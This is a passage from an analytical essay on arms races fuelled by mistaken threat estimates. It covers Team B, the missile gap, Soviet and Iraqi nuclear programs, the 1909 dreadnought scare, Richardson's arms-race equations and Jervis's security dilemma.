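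The agencies then made a second error, which was smaller but had greater consequences. They estimated that improved missiles first tested in 1977 would land within 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet tests showed about 400. These distances mattered because a missile silo survives anything but a very close explosion. The usual approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is:

chance = 1 − 0.5^(R²/C²)

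R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo, and C is the circular error probable. Suppose R is 300 metres. Two warheads with an error of 250 metres would have an 86 percent chance of destroying the silo. The chance would fall to 54 percent with an error of 400 metres and 22 percent with an error of 700 metres.

In 1981 U.S. intelligence agencies reported that a well-executed Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75 to 80 percent of American Minuteman missiles. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that level in 1991.

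### The second Committee and the build-up

Nitze and others revived the Committee on the Present Danger in November 1976, days after Jimmy Carter won the presidential election. Pipes was also a member. The Committee campaigned for higher military spending and against the SALT II treaty. Its members warned of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the 1980s when the Soviets could destroy most American land-based missiles and might use that advantage to coerce the United States.

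Ronald Reagan joined the Committee's board in 1979. As president he gave about thirty of its members government posts, including William Casey, who ran the CIA; Nitze, who negotiated on arms control; and Pipes, who joined the National Security Council staff. Pipes later defended his panel in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, presenting it as part of how the United States came to reject mutual assured destruction, the idea that each side is safe because each can destroy the other.

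Podvig counts the MX missile, the Trident II submarine missile and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative (Reagan's missile defence program) among the results of the vulnerability scare. The Committee was not solely responsible. Military spending had begun to rise under Carter, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 probably persuaded more Americans than any calculation about silo vulnerability.

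In 1983 the CIA revised its figures for Soviet military spending. It now believed that spending had grown by about 2 percent a year since 1976, roughly half its earlier estimate, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. The slowdown had therefore begun at about the time Pipes's panel was describing an intense build-up unrestrained by the needs of the civilian economy. Even so, the Soviet Union was still spending a great deal and adding many warheads.

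A presidential commission also reported in 1983 that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the new MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, whose supposed vulnerability had been a main argument for building the MX. American military spending continued to rise for several years.

### The case for Team B

The panel's view of Soviet doctrine was less eccentric than its critics sometimes suggest. In their own estimate of January 1977, also titled *Soviet Strategic Objectives*, the agencies agreed that the Soviets had not accepted mutual assured destruction. Soviet officers prepared to fight with nuclear weapons. Under a 1964 Warsaw Pact plan, which historians published after the Cold War, Czechoslovak troops would follow a wave of nuclear strikes through West Germany and reach Lyon in about nine days.

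A general can plan for a nuclear war without thinking he would win it. In the early 1990s a Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officials and officers about this. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that by the late 1960s they had accepted that nuclear forces served to deter. A 1968 study by the Soviet defence ministry found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. The officials also said that the arms industry had driven much of the build-up, which American analysts mistook for a sign of aggressive intent.

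The Soviets had meanwhile been studying photographs of American missile silos. They saw that the silos were poorly protected and close together, and concluded that the missiles must be for a first strike, since few would survive if the Soviets struck first.

Retired officers have reasons to remember themselves as peaceful, so the interviews alone would not settle the matter, but Podvig's documents support their accounts. The Soviet Union spent heavily on hardened silos, mobile missiles and early warning, all of which help a country retaliate. It considered guided warheads, which would have been far better for attacking silos, but did not deploy them in the late 1970s or early 1980s. Podvig found no sign that a first strike was an objective, though he does not claim that the Soviet programs were harmless.

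The idea of competing analysis has held up better than the panel's conclusions. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and argues that mirror-imaging still damages American assessments. Garthoff thinks Team B's direct effect on the estimates was small and that nearly all of its criticisms proved wrong. A CIA draft memorandum, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), considered whether the report was "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

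The Senate committee wanted outside reviews to continue, but with panels that represented a range of opinion. That seems the right lesson. Nobody on Pipes's panel had the job of asking how long the Soviet economy could bear the cost, a question that an analyst who expected Soviet weakness might have raised.

### Whether the inflation was deliberate

Neither a large error nor an interest in the result proves that anyone inflated a threat on purpose. Arthur Compton had an interest and seems to have been sincere. Proof would require evidence that people's claims differed from what they believed or had read, such as a private letter with a lower figure than the public one, an order to reach a particular conclusion, or a draft from which someone had removed inconvenient evidence. Repeating a claim after seeing it refuted would be weaker evidence, since people are good at finding reasons to doubt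 a refutation.

Acheson comes closest to meeting this standard, because he admitted to leaving out qualifications in order to persuade. But there is no sign that he privately thought the Soviet threat was small. He seems to have believed in the threat and overstated how clear the evidence for it was.

The evidence on Team B mostly concerns its sponsors. Senator Gary Hart, in a separate statement to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He had read the correspondence and thought some members of the advisory board cared more about changing the conclusions than about improving the work. Someone also leaked a one-sided account to the press, against the instructions of both Bush and the board's chairman. The committee could not identify the source.

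This shows a campaign to change the estimate, but it doesn't show that the campaigners were dishonest. The board's members could point to a decade of low missile forecasts as a reason to think the estimate was wrong. None of these documents shows Pipes or Nitze privately doubting what the panel wrote. Pipes published much the same argument under his own name in 1977 and was still defending it about ten years later. The panel also included the evidence against its view of the Backfire, which someone trying to deceive would probably have left out. On this evidence, Team B's report looks like an honest error by people the organisers chose because they were likely to make it.

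## Rival programs that were real, and threats that were underestimated

Most of the fears described so far were false or badly exaggerated. That may be because such fears usually are, or because false alarms make better stories. In other cases the rival really was building the weapon, and sometimes the threatened state underestimated the danger.

### The Soviet atomic project

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals at a library in Voronezh and found that British and American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret because it had become military, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

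He was right, but his evidence was weak. A similar silence in American journals led German scientists to infer an American nerve gas that did not exist. The Soviet government had stronger evidence because its spies in Britain had passed on the MAUD committee's conclusions in the autumn of 1941. Those conclusions came from inside the rival's program and independently supported his inference.

Even so, Stalin did not order a crash program until after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. In September 1942 the government told physicists to resume uranium research, and Igor Kurchatov took charge of a small laboratory the next year, but the work stayed modest. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, reportedly suspected that the spies' material was a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put Beria at the head of a committee with priority access to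 the country's resources. The first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium bomb, whose design Klaus Fuchs had supplied.

The Soviet Union reacted slowly to the American program despite having good evidence of it for almost four years, while the United States committed itself to producing a bomb in 1942 with almost no evidence of a German one. The war explains much of the difference. German troops were fighting in Stalingrad when Soviet research resumed, and the Soviet response depended on the resources the state could spare as well as on what it knew.

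### The surprise of August 1949

American analysts knew that the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb but misjudged when it would have one. Steury traces their estimates in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but called any such forecast "at best educated guesswork". By December 1947 they doubted it could come before 1953. From July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

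American estimates gave 1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but they also gave an earliest possible date, which people often leave out. The test came almost four years before the most probable date and less than a year before the earliest. Steury gives 24 August as the forecast's last appearance, but Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, found it in a CIA paper written on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test. An American aircraft had already collected fallout from the bomb when that paper was written.

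The earliest date was meant to be cautious. A State Department covering note to the July 1949 estimate explains that military planners used these reports and put "a premium on being safe", so the estimators assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. Even with that assumption, the earliest date they gave was too late.

The same note shows how a gap in the evidence misled the analysts. They had proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water, and reasoned that reactors using only heavy water could not produce enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. They could not rule out a graphite reactor, the type that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, but they had not heard "even low grade rumors" of suitable Soviet graphite.

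The larger mistake American analysts made was to think that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet program back. They relied on prewar geological surveys. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore, and Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium. But in January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was used only in nuclear work, to extract uranium metal from ore. Shipping papers later showed some of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow.

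On this evidence, the Soviets could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts wrote in June 1947 that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed the idea because the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size. In fact, the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed. A decade later, the agencies held on to a forecast of hundreds of missiles in much the same way when the expected tests did not appear.

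#### Why the agencies that judged Germany rightly missed this

Houghton asks why the United States, which had correctly assessed the German project, failed so badly with the Soviet one. He mainly blames the way atomic intelligence was organised. During the war Leslie Groves controlled all of it, from collecting evidence to delivering it to policymakers. After the war the government broke up his organisation and scattered the work among several agencies. Nobody hurried to rebuild it, because scientists and officials assumed they had years to spare. Estimates based on American and German experience made the danger look distant, which removed the reason to improve the intelligence. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, identifies this loss of centralised control as the main argument of Houghton's later book.

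American forecasts overestimated the German bomb program and underestimated the Soviet one, partly because the Americans making them respected Germany and looked down on the Soviet Union. American physicists had studied under Germans and held them in awe, but few thought as highly of Soviet industry. Groves had been very reluctant to rule out a German bomb. According to *(W)Archives*, in War on the Rocks, he predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build one, and Truman thought it would never match the American achievement.

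Houghton rejects the common view that Soviet secrecy made the intelligence failure inevitable, and the calcium reports support him, because they were good evidence that analysts set aside. But he may overrate what better organisation could have done. Groves had the Alsos mission and British agents inside Germany, and no degree of central control would have given him the same access in the Urals. Steury adds that the analysts did not allow for espionage or for the Soviets' advantage in knowing that a bomb would work.

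Discovering that an enemy's program was underestimated can also drive an arms program. Lewis Strauss called for an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb five weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, when his colleagues had just learned not to trust reassuring forecasts of when the Soviets would have the bomb.

### Iraq, missed and then imagined

In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium. Iraq responded by building a larger program in secret. Through the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks civilian nuclear work, visited the sites Iraq declared and reported nothing wrong.

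When the United States went to war with Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites. After the war, inspectors found more than twenty. Some had housed equipment for separating uranium with large magnets, a method the Americans had used at Oak Ridge and then abandoned. Western analysts had not looked for it because they considered it obsolete and assumed Iraq would too, which led them to underestimate the threat. Experts still disagree about how close Iraq had come to a bomb, but it was much closer than most of them had believed.

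Over the following years inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear program. When they left in December 1998, Western agencies lost their best source. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq was rebuilding the program and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. A main piece of evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department, who knew more about centrifuges, thought they were for artillery rockets. There were also reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, some of them based on forged documents.

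Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

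The first mistake contributed to the second. Both the American commission and the British inquiry under Lord Butler found that the memory of 1991 had made analysts wary of underestimating Iraq again. Iraq also gave them reasons for suspicion. Bollfrass notes in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* that Iraq had misled inspectors before, was not cooperating fully, and probably obscured its weapons programs deliberately to deter Iran.

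Governments took comfort from the inspections of Iraq in the 1980s but disregarded those of 2003, which deserved much more weight. The earlier inspectors saw only what Iraq chose to declare. The 2003 inspectors could go almost anywhere and knew what had been missed the first time.

### The naval scare of 1909

A rival can really be in an arms race even when forecasts of its progress are far too high. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much stronger than its predecessors that Britain's large lead in older ships lost much of its value. Germany began building dreadnoughts too, and in 1908 it passed a law to start four a year. It published the plan, so the program was known to exist.

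The British Admiralty came to believe that Germany was secretly building ships faster than its published schedule. Germany had promised two contracts to shipyards before its parliament voted the money, and the arms firm Krupp had greatly enlarged its capacity to make guns and turrets, the parts that took longest to make. Herbert Mulliner, the head of a British firm that made naval guns and wanted orders, was one of those who warned the government about Krupp.

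| Dreadnoughts in the German fleet, including battlecruisers | Number |
|---|---|
| Admiralty forecast for spring 1912 | 17 |
| Admiralty's view of what was possible by then | 21 |
| Actual number, spring 1912 | 9 |
| German assurance for the end of 1912 | 13 |
| Actual number, end of 1912 | 13 |

The Admiralty had calculated how much German yards and Krupp could produce and assumed that Germany intended to produce that much. The German government told London what it planned and kept to that plan, but the British could hardly rely on a rival's word. The Liberal cabinet had been divided between ordering four new ships and six. After a press campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", it ordered eight.

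Winston Churchill, who had argued in cabinet for four new battleships, later wrote that the Admiralty's gloomy forecast had not come true, but that he had been wrong about where events were heading. The extra ships contributed to Britain's comfortable lead in battleships when it went to war with Germany in 1914, but the forecast was wrong by almost half. A government that happens to need the weapons it built because of a mistaken forecast is lucky, since the same method could as easily have produced ships for a war that never came.

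### Which way the errors usually run

Several researchers have counted the errors in estimates of nuclear programs, with conflicting results. In an article for Good Authority, Bollfrass found ten underestimates for every overestimate since the 1960s. He calculates that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time.

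The political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo found nearly the reverse. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that Montgomery-Amo studied American assessments of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and judged that the United States had overestimated nine. The two men covered different periods and counted different things. If analysts overrate a country for five years and then judge it correctly for twenty, a count by country may record an overestimate even though a count by report would record mostly successes. At least one of the nine overestimates now looks doubtful. Montgomery-Amo thought American warnings about uranium enrichment in North Korea were probably inflated, but in November 2010, soon after Koch's article, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall full of centrifuges.

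The direction of error can also change quickly. Miller (2021) examined almost 200 American forecasts from 1957 to 1966 of whether countries would seek nuclear weapons, and found in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* that close to 80 percent were correct. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, only 44 percent of the predictions in 1957 and 1958 that a country would seek the bomb came true. Even when analysts expressed certainty, they were right only 43 percent of the time. From 1960 onwards, 84 percent of such predictions were correct. The early false alarms mostly concerned friendly countries such as Canada, Italy and Japan. Miller thinks the agencies learned from their mistakes, and he finds that new satellites can't explain the improvement because they were photographing other countries.

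None of these counts isolates cases in which a state fears that a rival is racing. Bollfrass comes closest, by comparing American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. Clear overestimates were a minority, and the agencies did not habitually exaggerate the danger unless they expected an arms race. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts gave better than even odds that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years. They thought it could have about a dozen by 1970, but India took two decades longer to build its arsenal.

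The same focus on China later led analysts to underestimate India. British intelligence wrote in December 1973 that India was unlikely to build weapons unless China or Pakistan gave it new cause. Five months later India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The agencies then overestimated India again, partly to make up for having missed the test, a sequence much like the one in Iraq. Expectations of a race with Brazil did not explain the errors about Argentina, so the finding about arms races depends on India alone.

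Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* examines estimates of Soviet strategic forces, a subject closer to the bomber and missile gaps. He compared about 300 American forecasts with figures published after the Cold War and found that more hawkish presidents received larger overestimates. He measured hawkishness partly from speeches the presidents gave before seeing any secret reports, so the reports could not have influenced those speeches.

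In his explanation, estimates can be biased without anyone ordering a false one. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a president is 80 percent sure the Soviets are building up their forces. He thinks his intelligence director is equally likely to be infallible or to be right 70 percent of the time. If the director reports a build-up, the president should now think it 56 percent likely that the director is infallible. If the director reports no build-up, the figure falls to 34 percent. A director who wants to keep his job therefore has a reason to shade his report towards what the president already believes, especially when nobody will soon learn the truth. This suggests that the bias depends on the president's beliefs, and a dovish president might receive estimates that were too low. There were also fewer than ten Cold War presidents, so 300 forecasts are weaker evidence than they may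 seem.

Some evidence suggests a more general lean towards alarm. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found security officials prone to false positives, meaning they too readily judged statements to be true. But the officials were answering survey questions, and a staff that spends months on one estimate may do better or worse.

### What chosen cases can support

Nobody appears to have made a full count of how often these fears are false. Such a count would need to include every case in which a state seriously suspected a rival of building a new weapon, even if the state did nothing, or was right and nobody found this remarkable.

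Without such a list, famous cases are a poor guide to how often such fears are correct. Suppose states had 40 such fears, 30 correct and 10 false. If historians wrote a book about every false one but only one in ten of the correct ones, there would be ten books about false alarms and three about real threats. A reader of those books would conclude that about three-quarters of such fears are false, when the true share is one quarter. Selection can also overrepresent real threats, because an inquiry is more likely after a surprise attack than after a feared weapon fails to appear.

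Selected cases can still show that something happens and how. The missile gap shows how a large, well-funded intelligence system can overestimate a rival, and the calcium from Bitterfeld shows how analysts in such a system can have good evidence of a real program and find reasons to dismiss it. Comparisons within a single case, such as the one between British and American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, are even more informative because both sets of forecasters had much the same evidence.

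The cases are also mostly American, largely because the United States has declassified so many of its estimates. Soviet leaders may have misjudged American weapons just as often, but outsiders have seen far fewer of their estimates.

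## Models of arms races driven by fear

Case histories can show that a state built weapons because of a false belief about a rival. They are much worse at showing how many weapons the belief added on each side, or when two frightened states will stop building. Researchers have used simple models to study both questions since the First World War.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during that war. His model follows the arms of two countries, X and Y. If x and y are the amounts of arms they have, then dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those amounts grow:

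dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, ky is X's reaction to Y's arms, and a larger k means that X reacts more strongly. The term −ax represents what Richardson called fatigue. The more arms X already has, the more they cost and the less willing X is to add to them. The constant g is grievance, a steady push to arm that would exist even if Y had no weapons. In the second equation, l, b and h are Y's equivalents of k, a and g.

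The race comes to rest when neither side's arms are changing. Setting both rates to zero gives x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b, and substituting each into the other gives:

x = (kh + bg)/(ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

If both sides have some grievance, the race settles at these levels only when ab is greater than kl. To see why, suppose Y acquires one extra unit of arms. X will eventually add k/a units in reply, and Y will answer each of those with l/b units of its own, so Y's one extra unit leads it to add another kl/ab units. When that fraction is less than 1, each round of replies is smaller than the last and arms levels settle. When it is 1 or more, the replies never shrink and both sides' arms grow without limit.

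With a and b at 1 and g and h at 10, each country would hold 10 units of arms if it ignored the other. With k and l at 0.5, each adds half of the other's arms to that 10, so both settle at 20.

In Richardson's model, each country reacts to its rival's actual arms, whereas a real government reacts to the arms it believes its rival has. The model is easily changed to include this. In the table below, Y always estimates X's arms correctly, but X may be wrong about Y's.

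| X's estimate of Y's arms | X's arms | Y's real arms | What X thinks Y has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Twice the real number | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Three times | 100 | 60 | 180 |
| Four times | no equilibrium | no equilibrium | |
| Always 20 too high | about 33 | about 27 | about 47 |

When X sees three times as many units as Y really has, X has 100 units to Y's 60 but thinks it is facing 180. It believes it is far behind when it is well ahead, as many Americans did during the missile gap.

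In every row except the first, X's mistake also raises Y's real arms. With a fixed overestimate of 20, Y's arms rise from 20 to about 27, an increase equal to a third of the overestimate. X's analysts would see this buildup and could take it as a sign that they had been right.

Overestimating an enemy's arms by a fixed amount has the same effect as adding a grievance, so it raises both sides' arms but can't make the race grow without limit. Overestimating them by a constant factor is more dangerous because it strengthens the reaction to every weapon the enemy adds. U.S. Air Force Intelligence made this second kind of error when it doubled the count of Bison bombers at the Moscow air show.

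Y can only react to what it sees, so if X's program is completely secret, l is zero and Y stays at 10 however frightened X becomes. Germany was roughly in this position after 1942. It did not know about the American program and built nothing in response to it.

The model also understates how long the effects of a mistake can last. It predicts that both sides would gradually return to 20 once X learned the truth, but the Kennedy administration bought 1,000 Minuteman missiles after satellites had shown that there was no missile gap.

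### How the model has fared against the evidence

*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews a century of attempts to test Richardson's equations. Richardson made the first attempt himself, using the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the equations predict for an unstable race, and he took this as support. He also noted that other wars had begun without an arms race beforehand.

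Exponential growth is weak evidence for the model, because other causes can produce it. Two countries will show the same curve if their arms industries each lobby successfully for more money every year, even if neither country pays attention to the other. Two countries that are both responding to a third will also show it.

Later researchers estimated the equations by testing whether one country's spending rose after its rival's did. They mostly found limited evidence of a stable relationship. India and Pakistan looked like the strongest example. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted the action–reaction pattern fairly well, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons.

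These tests are hard to interpret because the results are sensitive to how they are set up. A researcher has to decide whether to measure spending or numbers of weapons, which exchange rate to use, and how many years a country takes to respond. If the equations don't fit the data, any of these choices may be the reason. Smith adds that someone who wants to confirm the model can keep trying combinations until one fits. The terms are also ambiguous. Richardson took a and b to measure fatigue, but they could equally represent bureaucratic inertia without changing the equations.

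Tests that use actual arsenals can also mislead when a country is reacting to weapons its enemy does not have. A researcher who compared American and Soviet missile forces in 1960 would see the Americans building rapidly while the Soviets had almost no missiles, and might conclude that fear of the Soviet Union had little to do with it. A better test would compare American forces with the estimates of Soviet forces that American officials were reading at the time.

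The main rival explanation is that states arm for domestic reasons. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, called the action–reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought each country's armaments policy mostly followed its internal needs. Military services want new equipment, firms want contracts, and laboratories want to build the weapons they have just learned how to make. A country's arms last year are usually the best predictor of its arms this year, and this regularity, one of the strongest in the data, fits the domestic explanation.

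In the cases described earlier, domestic interests often promoted weapons programs by raising fear. The American Air Force and Yuri Ovchinnikov probably both got what they wanted sooner by warning about a rival than they would have by asking for it openly. Fear may therefore have been important even where an interest group gained from a program, because the group may have spread that fear itself.

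Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are useful for working out what happens if states react to each other in this way, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular pair of states does.

### The security dilemma

Richardson assumed that states react to each other's arms. John Herz, a political scientist, gave a reason for this in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living alongside each other with no authority above them have to worry about being attacked. Each group acquires power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. No group ever feels entirely secure, so the competition continues even if nobody wanted it.

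The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. According to the abstract of *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), he was the more pessimistic of the two about remedies and saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion.

The problem is worse between states than between neighbours. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. But Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that before 1914, a British navy strong enough to protect Britain's shipping was also strong enough to seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. British ministers complained that the German fleet could only be meant for attack, and tended to forget that their own fleet looked threatening to Germany.

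Jervis separates fear from greed using two games in which two states choose at the same time whether to arm. In the Stag Hunt, both states like mutual restraint best, and each arms only if it fears the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state would most like to be armed while the other is not, so it has a reason to arm even if it is sure the other will not. Better information about the rival can lead to mutual restraint in a Stag Hunt, but it helps much less in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. States in a Prisoner's Dilemma may still find it worth cooperating if they expect to deal with each other for many years.

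Officials can also miss the cooperative outcome because they never consider it. In 1903 a British army memo discussed whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It covered the cases where only Britain built, only Russia built, or both did. It favoured building because that was better than being the only country without a railway, and did not mention the possibility that neither would build. Truman's question in January 1950, "Can the Russians do it?", left out the same possibility.

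How much a state has to fear depends on what it would lose by holding back while its rival armed. A state that could survive falling behind can wait to see what the rival does. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides could agree about everything the Soviets were doing and still disagree about whether the United States could safely fall behind for a while.

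### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and on whether weapons for attacking look different from weapons for defending. The two factors together give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look the same** | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety must arm like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states can often be safe together |
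| **Weapons look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; the choice of weapons gives warning | Doubly stable: states can defend themselves without alarming anyone |

The advantage of defence matters for the same reason as the condition in Richardson's model. Suppose a country can offset an extra dollar of its rival's attacking forces with fifty cents of defences. It answers the rival's increase with a smaller one, the rival answers that with a smaller one still, and the race settles down. If defence costs more than attack, each reply has to be larger than the increase that caused it.

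Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right box, because fortifications make attacking harder than defending but an army can do either. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left box. Its leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected the next war to be short and to favour whoever moved first, so they armed quickly whenever a rival did. Jervis suggests this is why Richardson's theory fits those years well.

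The leaders of 1914 were wrong about the technology. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, so on Jervis's account Europe was in the bottom right-hand box, the safest of the four. Germany and France could both have protected themselves with strong defences. A false belief about how weapons would work helped to drive the arms race, even though each country may have judged its rivals' plans quite accurately.

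The scheme is harder to apply to nuclear weapons, partly because a defense against them can be threatening. When two countries deter each other by threatening each other's cities, a country that shields its own cities could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis regarded missiles on submarines as mainly defensive. They were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not easily be aimed at the other side's submarines, so each country could build as many as it liked without the other needing to respond. Missiles in silos could be used for either retaliation or a first strike, which helps to explain why each side suspected the other's in the 1970s.

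Many other weapons are just as ambiguous. Jervis admits that naval forces and tactical aircraft are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. The distinction helps even less with weapons still in the laboratory, where research on defending against a germ may look to outsiders like research on using it.

### Spirals and appeasement

A state that sees its rival arming can respond with threats and weapons of its own or try to reduce tensions, and either choice may make matters worse. Jervis described both mistakes in a 1976 book, and an MIT course handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares them.

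In the spiral model, a state punishes or threatens its rival, expecting it to behave better. But the rival was acting only out of fear, and the threat frightens it more, so it arms. The first state decides that it was too mild and threatens again. Two countries with small differences can end up close to war this way. The remedy is conciliation. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera notes that people use "spiral" for any conflict that feeds itself like this, and that the security dilemma is only one possible cause.

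In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to a rival that really is aggressive. The rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the state finally decides to stand firm, the rival doesn't believe it, goes too far, and starts a war that neither expected. The remedy is to refuse concessions from the beginning.

The deterrence model fits a rival that knows its aims are larger than it admits and assumes that everyone else knows this too. Such a rival reads any concession as weakness. Concessions are also more dangerous when the rival is already powerful or when they would give it the means to take more. The handout suggests that conciliation may be safer with a rival that sincerely sees itself as the victim, even if it has behaved aggressively, because it will regard firmness as an unprovoked attack.

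Leaders fall into spirals partly because they know their own intentions and assume that the rival knows them too. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Dean Acheson whether any country had reason to fear the treaty that created NATO. Acheson replied that any country that thought so should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved Soviet guilt. Jervis points out that leaders who think this way also underestimate the drawbacks of building weapons, because they consider the money spent but not the rival's response.

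The opposite mistake has done at least as much harm. British leaders in the 1930s believed that mutual fear had helped cause the First World War, and they treated Hitler as a man whose limited grievances they could satisfy.

A state's behaviour seldom shows which model applies, because a frightened country and a greedy one may build the same weapons. Archives do not always settle the question either. Jervis (2001) wrote *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* after many Soviet records had become available, and concluded that it mostly was not. Each side wanted the other's influence in the world to shrink, and he doubts that even the best diplomacy could have ended the conflict. But he thinks the arms competition may have been a security dilemma from the mid-1960s, when both sides could retaliate after any attack but still worried about falling behind.

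Two governments can have a real conflict over Berlin or Korea and also build thousands of weapons out of mistaken fear. Showing that the conflict was real therefore does not show that the weapons were necessary.

### When restraint reassures

If a spiral is possible, a state may want to show that it is not a threat. Charles Glaser, a political scientist who developed Jervis's argument in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) and elsewhere, treats this as a problem of information. When a state arms, its rival becomes relatively weaker and may also become surer that the state is greedy. Restraint can undo both effects, but it changes the rival's mind only if a greedy state would have been less likely to show the same restraint. Buying defences instead of offensive weapons can reassure the rival when the two can be told apart, because a state planning an attack would want offensive weapons.

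Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) makes a similar point about gestures in general. A promise gives little reassurance because an aggressor can make one as easily as anyone else. A gesture reassures when it requires a sacrifice that a country seeking only safety would accept but an aggressor would not. Kydd also argues that the amount of trust a country needs before it can safely hold back depends heavily on the stakes.

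Suppose, using invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country, arming while the rival holds back is worth 8, and both sides arming is worth 5. If holding back while the rival arms is worth 0, the country should hold back when it is more than about 71 percent sure that the rival will too. If that outcome is instead worth −100, the country needs to be more than 98 percent sure.

Now suppose the country thinks its rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and that a peaceful rival will hold back if the country does. The rival then scraps some of its attacking forces, which a peaceful state would do 60 percent of the time and an aggressive one 10 percent. This raises the chance that the rival is peaceful from 50 to about 86 percent, which is enough to justify restraint if the worst outcome is valued at 0, but far too little if it is valued at −100. The same sincere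 gesture can therefore persuade a country to hold back on conventional forces but not on a weapon that people expect to be decisive.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons shows how a gesture can fail to reassure a rival that cannot verify it. A country that was cheating could also have made the announcement and opened an empty laboratory to visitors. The Soviet army in Europe was easier to judge because satellite images showed how it was arranged. Jervis thinks the Soviet Union could have reassured the West years earlier by giving up a force built for attack, as Mikhail Gorbachev eventually realised.

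Restraint is also safer when a state can find out quickly that its rival has cheated. Inspections help, and so does dividing one large bargain into many small ones, because neither side then loses much if the other breaks its word. The pledge against the hydrogen bomb that Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed would have been hard to break secretly, because other countries would very probably have detected a test.

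### When hurrying pays: an illustrative calculation

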